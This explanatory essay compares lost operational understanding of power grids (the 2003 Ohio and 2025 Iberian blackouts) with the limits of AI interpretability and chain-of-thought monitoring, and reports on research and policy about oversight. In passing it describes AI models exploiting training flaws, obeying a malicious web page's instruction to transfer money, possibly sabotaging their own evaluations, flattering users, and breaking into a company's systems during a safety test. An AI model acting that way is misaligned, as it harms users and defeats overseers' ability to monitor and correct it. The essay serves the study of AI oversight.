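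Sensors spread slowly until the government helped pay for them. According to NASPI, an industry group that promotes them, North America had only 200 networked sensors in 2009, all research-grade. The U.S. Energy Information Administration put the number at about 500 in March 2012, and NASPI later counted almost 1,700. Federal grants of $165 million, matched by private companies, paid for most of these.

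The sensors might have helped in 2003. According to a news report quoted in SEJ's *New Tools for Keeping the Lights On*, two of them recorded signs of trouble an hour before the blackout but were not connected to transmit the readings. An hour would have been enough time to act. But FirstEnergy's operators received several warnings by telephone that afternoon and did not recognise the problem, so the sensor readings would have helped only if the operators had trusted them over their own screens.

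### Ninety seconds in Spain

Spain was sunny and exporting about five gigawatts of electricity on the morning of 28 April 2025. *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* (2026), from the British energy research centre UKERC, explains that sunny days can be difficult for the grid because solar panels near customers supply much of their electricity, so less power flows through the main lines and the voltage rises.

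Twice shortly after noon, power swung back and forth across the grid for several minutes. Spanish and French operators followed an agreed procedure, reducing exports and reconnecting lines. The swings died down, but the lines were now carrying less power, so the voltage rose. Operators had also switched off some shunt reactors, devices that absorb reactive power, because the voltage had dipped during the swings. They had to switch these back on by hand, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use.

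The collapse took less than 90 seconds. This timeline combines Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* with *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal*, a 2026 presentation by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large wind and solar plants cut their output by about 500 megawatts |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 megawatts |
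| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 megawatts |
| 12:33:17 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces start to disconnect, removing 928 megawatts |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to fall out of step with the rest of Europe's grid |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

Many of these plants had been absorbing reactive power. When one disconnected because of high voltage, the grid lost that absorption, the voltage rose further, and more plants disconnected. Spanish rules made this worse by requiring wind and solar plants to absorb reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. A solar farm that halved its output also halved its absorption, even if the voltage was already too high.

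There was also very little margin between the voltages Spain permitted and those at which power plants could disconnect. Most of Europe keeps its 400-kilovolt lines below 420 kilovolts, but Spain allowed up to 435 at times, and some plants could disconnect above 435. Others had protective equipment that disconnected them at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

Emergency systems in both countries worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They were meant mainly for electricity shortages, when cutting off customers helps match demand to supply. Cutting off customers also reduces the load on the lines, which tends to raise the voltage.

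ENTSO-E convened a panel of 49 experts from grid operators and regulators, led by two from Austria and Hungary, whose grids the blackout had not affected. In their final report, published in March 2026, they attributed the blackout to many interacting factors and called it Europe's first from excess voltage. They found in simulations that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with the rest of Europe even with much more inertia, the resistance of heavy spinning generators to sudden changes in speed. In the public argument about renewable energy, some commentators had blamed the blackout on a lack of inertia, which most wind and solar plants don't provide.

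### What the panel could not find out

The panel could not explain why some plants had disconnected before the collapse, because their owners said they had no recordings of the fault. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the report's warning that clocks were not synchronised accurately enough to determine the order of many events. Some disconnections may be missing from the timeline. Digital Substation, a trade publication, adds that there were too few phasor measurement units to reconstruct the earlier swings fully. European investigators still did not have enough of the synchronised recorders that the American inquiry had asked for more than twenty years earlier.

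Records from Portugal and France arrived on time, but Spanish ones were harder to get, according to ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* (2026). ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) lists letters to the Spanish ministry and Red Eléctrica, Spain's grid operator, about the data the panel needed. Some of the information was still missing when the panel published its first report in October 2025, according to Modern Power Systems' *Six months after the Iberian blackout*. The panel has since recommended a permanent system for sharing data, so that companies don't have to negotiate the legal terms after each incident.

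Stronger legal powers would have sped up the work, but investigators still could not have obtained recordings that companies never made. Recorders must be installed before a failure, at plants whose owners may see no reason to pay for them.

Rooftop solar was the least visible part of the grid. Data from two makers of inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, showed that panels had shut down as the voltage rose. The investigators inferred from this and the unexpected rise in demand on local networks that many other solar panels had also shut down, but they could not say exactly how many.

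These gaps do not cast much doubt on the overall explanation, since voltage measurements from across the grid and the panel's simulations both support it. They matter more for deciding who was responsible, because a plant broke the rules if it disconnected before the voltage reached the permitted level.

### Competing accounts of who was responsible

In its own account, published in June 2025, Red Eléctrica (2025) said that certain power plants had failed to control voltage as the rules required and that its reactors had worked correctly. The Spanish government published its report the same week, with a public version of 182 pages (McArdle, 2025). The government spread responsibility more widely. It found that Red Eléctrica had scheduled too few plants to control voltage that day, that those plants had absorbed too little reactive power, and that some other plants had disconnected improperly.

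Two large power companies, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for a review by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an American research organisation. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026) concentrates on how the grid as a whole was run. The number of plants scheduled to control voltage was the lowest of 2025, partly because one had dropped out the night before and nobody had replaced it. Operators had made more than a hundred manual switching changes that morning, which can make it hard to keep track of a grid's state. The swings kept returning, which EPRI takes as a sign that the operators had treated the symptoms rather than the cause.

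EPRI says it does not assign blame, but its review suited the companies that paid for it. Those companies own many of the conventional power stations that Red Eléctrica had criticised, and Iberdrola supplied much of the data. Red Eléctrica's account also suited its own interests. The European panel's findings support part of each account. Several large conventional plants had often missed their reactive power targets, but the rules set no required response time and no financial penalty for falling short.

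All these accounts describe much the same mechanism. Sanchez Molina, in *Shedding light on the Iberian blackout*, found the panel's work largely consistent with the government's earlier version. The accounts differ on whether the power plants should have absorbed more reactive power or Red Eléctrica should have arranged for more plants to do so. A simulation can show that either would have helped, but it can't establish who had the duty to act.

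### What Spain has changed

Before the blackout, Red Eléctrica had already seen that wind and solar plants should help control voltage, and was waiting for the regulator to approve a rule change. The regulator approved it in June 2025, about six weeks after the blackout. Red Eléctrica has also kept more gas-fired plants running to control voltage, which makes electricity more expensive.

The panel's 22 recommendations include keeping Spain's voltage within the limits used elsewhere in Europe, switching reactors automatically, and checking the settings that make plants disconnect. The panel also wants every unexpected disconnection investigated, even when nothing else goes wrong. Its spokespeople said new power plants should have to control voltage, but someone still had to assess whether upgrading existing ones was worth the cost.

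These recommendations are voluntary, and the panel is not responsible for checking whether anyone follows them. North America's experience suggests this is a weakness. Reliability rules there were voluntary before 2003, and FirstEnergy broke several of them without penalty. Spain's new rule on wind and solar plants is binding, but many other proposals need money or legislation, and the companies involved disagree about who should pay.

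### Are blackouts normal accidents?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that certain technologies will have serious accidents however well people run them. These technologies have many parts that can interact in unexpected ways, and the parts are so tightly linked that a failure spreads before anyone can work out what is happening. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they are inevitable, even if they are rare. Adding safety devices may not help, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest.

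Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, researchers at Berkeley, replied by studying organisations that ran dangerous systems with very few accidents. They spent time on aircraft carriers, with air traffic controllers and at a Californian power company. They found that staff in these "high-reliability organisations" trained constantly, reported small mistakes without fear of punishment and, in an emergency, let whoever knew most about the problem take charge, whatever their rank.

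Both blackouts involved the kind of interaction that Perrow described. In Ohio, the backup computer took over the program that had disabled the first one, and relays meant to protect the grid disconnected lines that had no fault. In Spain, the procedure for reducing the swings raised the voltage, and each plant that disconnected to protect itself put the others in more danger. The final collapse took seven minutes in 2003 and less than 90 seconds in 2025, too fast for people to intervene.

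But people had plenty of time to act before the final minutes. FirstEnergy could have trimmed its trees months earlier, and its support staff could have asked the control room whether the alarms worked. In Spain, excess voltage had been disconnecting power plants for years. EPRI (2025) cites a 2023 presentation in which a Red Eléctrica employee counted the hours of excess voltage and the plants it had disconnected. A high-reliability organisation would have treated each disconnection as a warning. UKERC considers the conditions on the day of the blackout difficult but manageable.

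This evidence favours the Berkeley researchers on whether people could have prevented these two blackouts, since ordinary care would probably have been enough, and Perrow on why the failures spread so far. The Berkeley group's findings are hard to apply to a whole grid, because an aircraft carrier has one captain and a crew that trains together, while Spain's grid includes thousands of plant owners and households with no common commander. Perrow's theory is hard to prove wrong with accidents alone, because after almost any disaster investigators can find both an interaction that nobody foresaw and a person who could have been more careful.

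### When understanding goes out of date

Engineers had long understood the physics behind the Spanish blackout. They knew that lightly loaded lines raise the voltage and that power can swing across a large grid. Their mechanistic understanding of the grid's parts was good, but their operational understanding had fallen behind.

The Spanish procedure for controlling voltage dated from March 2000, when the country had some wind power and almost no solar. Conventional power stations could control the voltage, so it did little harm that the few renewable plants did not. The unchanged procedure became dangerous as solar farms replaced those power stations on sunny days. The procedure for calming swings worked on 28 April, as it had before, but the grid could no longer tolerate its side effect.

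Europe's official scale for grid incidents had the same problem. It counts high voltage as a violation only when the voltage stays high for more than 30 seconds. According to a section of the panel's report reprinted in *Informe final sobre el apagón* (2026), a Spanish blog post, the voltage in Spain was above the threshold for 16 seconds before it collapsed. The scale therefore recorded the blackout but not the high voltage that led to it. It did not register the earlier swings either.

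The grid had changed, but people had also failed to act on what they knew about the change. Red Eléctrica had noticed that the rules were out of date, and EPRI found signs of the same trouble on 22 and 24 April, days before the blackout. The Ohio blackout fits this explanation less well, because FirstEnergy had never properly studied its weak points and so had no earlier understanding to go out of date.

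Fogbank's makers could write down what they had learned about the impurity and expect it to remain true, but a correct account of how the Spanish grid behaved in April 2025 becomes less useful with every solar farm, battery and gas plant that opens or closes. Grid engineers therefore have to keep testing whether old procedures are still safe. Britain offers a cautious example. On 22 April 2026, sources that Britain counts as zero-carbon supplied a record 98.8% of its generation for half an hour. UKERC expects the grid operator to try running without fossil fuels for short periods first, and to make it routine only if those trials go well.

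## What is understood about large AI models, and what is being lost

Engineers knew the physics of the Spanish grid, but their understanding of how the whole grid behaved had fallen behind. Developers of large AI models can look up every number inside a model and repeat every calculation it performs, yet they can explain only a little of what it does. Nobody has ever been able to explain the rest, so there is no understanding of it to lose. But people can lose the means of gaining that understanding, and some of those means got worse in 2026.

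### Why developers cannot explain their own models

A large language model is a long chain of calculations that takes in text and predicts the next word. The calculations depend on billions of numbers called weights, which start out random. During training, a program compares each prediction with the word that actually came next and adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this over an enormous amount of text. Developers then train the model further by strengthening the calculations that led to answers people preferred or a computer could confirm were right.

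In ordinary software, a video game character speaks a line because a programmer put it there, but nobody writes down how a large AI model should summarise a report or translate a poem. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, draws this contrast in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) and quotes his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that AI systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the design, the data and the training method, and then look at what the training has produced.

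Developers have some operational understanding of large AI models. They know which training methods tend to work, and they can test a finished model and often find problems. But they usually cannot predict what changing a particular group of weights would do. The programmers who wrote an old program at least had a theory of it before they left, but a trained model has never had an author with such a theory.

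Amodei goes too far in calling this lack of understanding "essentially unprecedented in the history of technology", since doctors have long used anaesthetics without fully understanding how they work. But AI is different in one respect, because its developers cannot explain something they made themselves, whereas doctors did not make the brain.

### Finding concepts inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside a model represent. They began with models that recognise images. These models contain units called neurons, each of which combines numbers from earlier in the calculation. Some neurons had a clear meaning. For example, one responded to cars, and researchers could see that it did so partly by detecting wheels underneath.

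Language models were harder, because most of their neurons respond to a jumble of unrelated words and ideas. A model can represent more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Researchers call this superposition. To pull the concepts apart, they train a second, smaller system called a sparse autoencoder. It takes the activity of a set of neurons at one moment, x, and tries to rebuild it from a long list of candidate concepts, or features, with strengths f₁, f₂ and so on. In a common version, training makes this quantity as small as possible:

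error = |x − x̂|² + λ·(f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ)

Here x̂ is the rebuilt activity, and no strength can be negative. The first term penalises a poor copy, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them. Because each extra feature adds to the error, the system tends to settle on features specific enough that a few at a time can rebuild the activity. Researchers then look at which texts activate a feature and name it.

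According to Amodei, Anthropic found more than 30 million features this way in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model. One stood for hedging or hesitating, and another for genres of music that express discontent. There were so many features that the researchers had an AI model do much of the labelling. When they strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model kept mentioning the bridge in unrelated conversations, so the feature was affecting what the model wrote.

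Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, 30 million is at most 3% of them. That percentage is a poor measure of how much of the model's behaviour people can explain, because a few common concepts may matter far more than millions of rare ones, and a list of concepts does not show how the model combines them.

### How a model got from Dallas to Austin

To see how concepts combine, researchers trace which features activate which others. In the best-known example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, the features for Texas and "capital" together activate one for Austin, and the model answers correctly. It might instead have associated Dallas directly with Austin, and nobody could have told from the answer alone which method it used.

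Anthropic's researchers published this trace in March 2025. To check it, they replaced the features for Texas with those for California, and the model answered Sacramento. They had predicted the effect of the change, so for this one question they had a mechanistic understanding of part of the calculation. They also found a direct shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route.

The same researchers tried their method on short prompts they had picked themselves, and said it gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of them. Even for that quarter, the method captured only a fraction of the calculation, and it could take someone hours to understand what the model did with a prompt of a few dozen words. Nobody has a comparable figure for the tasks AI agents now work through, which run to many thousands of words.

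Simple behaviour can also have a complicated explanation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites a 2022 study of how a small language model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The explanation involved more than two dozen attention heads, the parts of a model that move information from one word to another.

The methods have had some practical use. In an exercise Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic gave a model a flaw, such as a habit of exploiting loopholes in its tasks, and other teams had to work out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. The test was somewhat easy, since the teams knew there was a flaw to find.

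### The aim for 2027

In the same essay, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to reach the point by 2027 where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems". He compared this to a medical scan that could reveal problems, such as a tendency to deceive, without the doctor having to ask. He gave a longer timeline for making the tools dependable for even very advanced AI, saying he would bet strongly on five to ten years. He also worried that AI might reach the level of "a country of geniuses in a datacenter" as early as 2026 or 2027.

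As of December 2026, the goal looks distant. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, tests leading models before release. Its report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that no other method can yet fully replace reading the reasoning that a model writes out. If interpretability could already detect most problems, losing that written reasoning would matter much less. Progress could still be rapid in 2027, particularly if AI systems do more of the research.

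Some people in the field have lowered their expectations. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler method at detecting harmful requests, and it moved effort away from developing them. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety doubts that tracing individual mechanisms is the right approach. Glitchwire's *Rethinking mechanistic interpretability in AI* reports his view that safety needs points of leverage, not total understanding. He prefers to look for broad patterns of activity, such as one that goes with dishonesty, and to strengthen or weaken them directly. Anaesthetists made their drugs much safer without fully understanding how they worked, but they knew the signs that a patient was dying, and it is less clear what the equivalent warning signs are in an AI model.

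Defenders of detailed interpretability accept part of the criticism. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* admits that researchers have little reason to apply stricter tests, because a more rigorous paper may look no more impressive than the last one. It argues that the field should learn to value rigour. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* compares working without a theory of AI models to doing epidemiology without genetics, though it also favours fewer toy problems. Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools, gives an example of their possible use in *On optimism for interpretability*. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had said that it felt "off", and better tools might have let them trace that impression to a cause. Goodfire acknowledges that current methods can explain a model's behaviour only in aggregate,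 not a particular response.

The two camps disagree mainly about whether a model has an explanation short enough for people to use. If it does, the work so far is an early stage of a science like genetics. If a faithful explanation would be nearly as complicated as the model itself, researchers could keep finding features for decades without being able to predict what a model will do next.

Automation may help with the volume of work. Amodei expects a model to contain millions of circuits, the groups of connected features that a trace reveals, and people had found only a small number by hand. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) describes using automated research to develop interpretability tools, and *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (2026) cites an Oxford research agenda for using interpretability to automate the auditing and control of AI models. People can check an AI system's explanation without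 trusting the system, by making the change it describes and seeing whether the prediction comes true, as Anthropic did with California. But they could do this for only a small sample of several million circuits, and no person would have read the explanations for the rest.

### Reading what a model writes

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, mostly in plain English. For a few years, this visible reasoning, or chain of thought, gave developers an easier way to see some of what a model was doing.

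Models write out their reasoning before answering because they can do only a limited amount of computation for each word. To produce a word, a model passes information through a fixed number of layers, one after another. A model with 100 layers that answers immediately can carry out a sequence of at most about 100 steps. If it first writes 1,000 words, and each word feeds back in at the first layer, it can carry out a sequence of as many as 100,000. Any long sequence of steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which works as a scratchpad.

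In July 2025, about 40 researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere described the text that models write while reasoning as an opportunity for safety. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gave two reasons why this text is informative. A model needs to write out reasoning to complete hard tasks, and its training often leads it to do so on easier ones too. Developers had already used the text to discover that a model was exploiting a flaw in its training, and to notice faulty tests. One model that had been misled by malicious instructions on a web page wrote, "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to".

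Much of a model's calculation has never appeared in its written reasoning, and what does appear may misrepresent how the model reached its answer. When a model can do a task without writing out its reasoning, harmless-looking text is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Korbak and colleagues warned against taking false comfort from such text.

They also called the opportunity fragile, because it depended on how companies trained their models. Models write readable English largely because they learned from text written by people. But developers increasingly train them by rewarding correct final answers, whatever the working looks like, and with enough of this training the text may drift from ordinary language. Developers might also reward the text itself for being short or inoffensive, which could make it a less accurate record. Or they might change the design so that a model can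 do more of its reasoning before it has to write anything.

### Models that write less down

In September 2026 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI had done something of this last kind. Its anonymous source said that Astra, OpenAI's new model, used a technique called recurrent depth, which runs information through the same layers more than once before producing a word. A model that went through its 100 layers twice could take about 200 steps per word. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that the technique is commercially appealing because it lets a smaller and cheaper model perform better. The drawback is that the model depends less on writing out its reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the 2025 paper, said that if the report was true, it might be the worst development for AI safety so far.

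*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is also an author of that paper, which asked developers to measure how well people can monitor their models and to publish the results. Pachocki replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of that of GPT-4, a 2023 model that could do little without writing. He did not deny that Astra used recurrence. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports his assurance that OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable. According to *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026), OpenAI disputes the report. It accepts that Astra writes out its reasoning less often than earlier models did but says it did not intend this. Pachocki also told reporters that monitoring models' reasoning would keep getting harder.

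Later measurements suggest that the argument focused too much on depth, because a model can get much better at unwritten reasoning without a matching increase in depth. The UK AI Security Institute gave models mathematics problems without letting them write any working. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the results, says that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For earlier models the limit was about six minutes. These times are estimates of difficulty, but the increase is nearly sevenfold, while Astra's depth is at most about twice GPT-4's.

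OpenAI's own researchers found that models get better at reasoning without writing as they get better at predicting text, the basic skill that the first stage of training develops (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*). Some design changes add to the effect. The researchers call their measures imperfect, but they conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as companies scale them up. If so, this kind of monitoring is becoming less effective partly as a side effect of ordinary progress, and avoiding recurrent depth would slow the decline without stopping it.

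Researchers at the UK institute had expected something like this. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, May 2026) used interviews with 25 experts to describe how oversight might weaken. A follow-up report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), found that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor models were weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated.

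Other results are more encouraging. Companies want shorter reasoning because it costs less, but it could also be less informative. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) tested several ways of training models to write less. Their reasoning often became a less accurate record of how they reached their answers, though some methods shortened it by 40% to 65% without that loss. In most cases it remained about as useful for monitoring. Where it became less useful, the loss depended on how much the training had shortened it, and reasoning that was short to begin with was not necessarily worse.

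*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) goes further and trains models to keep their reasoning informative. This worked even on models whose reasoning had already become less useful. But the gains might not last through further training, or as models get better at reasoning without text. Both results concern what a model writes, so neither could reveal steps that it no longer needs to write down, unless developers are willing to have it write them anyway and pay for the extra text.

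### What outsiders cannot see

Companies that develop AI also use it in their own research, as UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) notes. *Evaluation Awareness*, a report from the AI policy think tank IAPS, says that developers used two models, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, to debug the software for evaluating those same models. The think tank worries that an untrustworthy model could sabotage its own test. A less dramatic risk, suggested by experiments with programmers, is that people who hand over the debugging don't learn what the test really measures, which they would have learned by debugging it themselves.

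Training a large model takes a lot of tacit knowledge that people could lose, such as a sense of which odd result is a bug and which is a discovery. Staff acquire it by running experiments that go wrong. If AI agents run most of the experiments, the next group of researchers may know how to commission a model but not how to tell when something strange has happened in its training. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Robert West, a researcher at the Swiss university EPFL, warn of a "narrowing window to understand AI", according to TechRadar's *Microsoft CSO acknowledges that humans are struggling to keep up with AI*. They note that AI systems now design and refine other AI systems.

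People outside the companies struggle even to find out how much of the research AI does, because the companies decide what to publish. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, to make the companies tell the government this. The argument about Astra shows how little information outsiders normally have. The public learned of a possible change in the design of one of the world's most capable models from an anonymous source, and when Hashim's publication asked OpenAI for more detail, the company referred it back to Pachocki's social media post.

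Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that outside testers are also struggling with the pace of releases and the soaring cost of computing, just as the abilities they test for are becoming harder to measure. During a safety test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Mills reports that a researcher who analysed the incident said AI agents generate so much activity that people cannot realistically monitor it without using more AI.

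Companies also replace their models quickly. Anthropic published features it had found in Claude 3 Sonnet in May 2024 and retired the model in July 2025. The methods carry over to newer models, and some of the findings probably do too, but researchers can't know which without repeating the work. In November 2025 Anthropic promised to keep the weights of its publicly released models for as long as the company exists. This should prevent the permanent loss of the models themselves, but outsiders can study a stored model only if Anthropic gives them access.

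### Has science always lost understanding?

In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) hold that science exists partly to give people a lasting, shared understanding of the world. They also raise a sceptic's objection to this view, that scientists have long depended on work they could not reproduce themselves, and science has coped. Few physicists, for example, can derive all the results that their instruments depend on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does.

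They reply that when one group stopped doing a task, the understanding usually passed to somebody else. Physicists could forget how an instrument worked because they could ask its makers. But an AI system can take over a task without any person acquiring the understanding that goes with it. Earlier tools automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can also do the checking.

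Heidari and Mohseni's example is the four-colour theorem, according to which four colours are enough to fill in any flat map without giving neighbouring regions the same colour. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it with a computer that checked more cases than any person could. Mathematicians argued over whether this was a proof, but came to accept it, partly because people had devised the strategy and could understand the program. In October 2026 OpenAI released a large set of new mathematical results from an internal model. Many have proofs that a computer can check, so a mathematician can be certain they are true without knowing why.

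The reply describes the difference well but slightly overstates how well people preserved understanding in the past. The people who understood Fogbank and many old government programs retired without passing on what they knew. The reply also applies better to the skills of AI researchers, which could disappear as AI does more of their work, than to the inner workings of AI models, which no person understood to begin with.

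Some economists think that the loss could feed on itself. Daron Acemoglu and two colleagues proposed a mathematical theory of this in 2026, which Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, simplify as follows:

next year's knowledge = (1 − δ)·G + λ·e

G is the stock of general knowledge that people share, on a scale from zero to one. Each year a fraction δ of it is lost, and people's own effort, e, adds λ·e. The gains and losses balance when G = λ·e/δ. If δ and λ are both 0.1 and effort is 0.8, knowledge settles at 0.8. If AI's answers are so good that people halve their effort, knowledge gradually falls to 0.4. In the full theory, people need general knowledge to make use of particular answers, and the AI depends on it too, so the decline can accelerate into a collapse.

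The result depends on how sharply people cut their effort, which the theory does not measure. There is some evidence that they do cut it. Questions on Stack Overflow, a public site where programmers help one another, fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may be doing the same thinking in private, where researchers can't count it. Kallel and El Louadi add that people have raised similar alarms about many earlier technologies. They also object that the theory assumes AI cannot produce general knowledge, and the mathematics of 2026 makes that assumption hard to keep. A narrower worry remains, that shared knowledge will keep growing while the part of it that any person understands does not.

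### Keeping AI models open to scrutiny

Most proposals start with visible reasoning. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to measure how informative it is, publish the results with each model, and consider them when deciding what to train or release. For instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if its reasoning became less readable during training. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) suggests a measure that is easy to run, in which an AI model scores whether people could follow the text and whether it contains the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Cullen O'Keefe and Christoph Winter argue more firmly in *Suspicious Minds* (2026) that advances in capability "cannot come at the expense of AI scrutability".

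There are good arguments against making that an absolute rule. Korbak and colleagues themselves warned that firm commitments to preserve visible reasoning in its current form could get in the way of something better. Training that corrects a model's reasoning directly may make the text a less reliable record, but it might also make the model behave much better, which could be worth the loss. A company that refuses a more efficient design also gives an advantage to competitors that accept it. And if Wang and colleagues are right that better prediction alone reduces how much of a model's reasoning we can see, a strict rule would forbid most progress in AI. Some people want that, but they would need to argue for it on broader grounds than keeping reasoning readable.

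Korbak and colleagues made no recommendation on whether to show the reasoning to users. Showing it would let more people catch problems. But a company that publishes the reasoning has a motive to make it look respectable, and training the model to do that could make the reasoning less reliable as evidence.

Another approach is to design models to be understandable from the start. Bryon Aragam, quoted in Chicago Booth's *Can we break open AI's black box?*, believes that even the biggest neural network can have "interpretability baked in from the beginning". This would avoid much of the work of recovering understanding later. No one has yet shown that it can be done without making the largest models worse or more expensive, and the companies that train those models have built their methods around opaque ones.

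Heidari and Mohseni accept that people will use results they do not understand, but want them to keep track of which ones these are. A paper reporting a result found by AI would state whether anyone can explain it, and later work that relied on the result would have to mention this, so that readers remained aware of the gap. Funders would pay people to work out explanations, starting with the results whose failure would do the most damage or that the most other work depends on. This proposal is close to the balance sheet that Jonathan Zittrain proposed for intellectual debt. Heidari and Mohseni's proposal is for scientific findings, but a company could keep a similar record of which of its models' behaviours it can explain.

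The main objection is that money spent explaining a treatment that already works can't be spent finding the next one, and that if AI-led research could cure a disease years sooner, people would die while waiting for the cure to be understood. Heidari and Mohseni reply that their rules would let doctors use the treatment in the meantime, as they did with anaesthetics, and would allow a faster route for emergencies. They concede that this does not fully answer the objection. An explanation is also less useful where people can check the output directly. A programmer can test code without knowing how the AI wrote it, but nobody can test in advance everything that an agent with access to a company's network might do.

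In 2025 Amodei wanted governments to make companies publish their safety practices, including how they use interpretability, but he thought it too early to require particular tests because nobody knew what a law should require. He also favoured restricting exports of advanced chips to China, to give interpretability another year or two to catch up. That would help only if American companies used the time to work on interpretability instead of just building stronger models.

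By December 2026 American politicians were considering much stricter measures. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals in Congress, each of which would create a regulator to oversee the evaluation of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. One would require a company to get approval before every release. The White House had also given leading developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Auditors with enough access could see evidence that companies now keep to themselves, such as how a model's design has changed. But they would still have to examine the model with today's tools, so Amodei's difficulty remains, and no law can yet specify an inspection that would show what a model is going to do.
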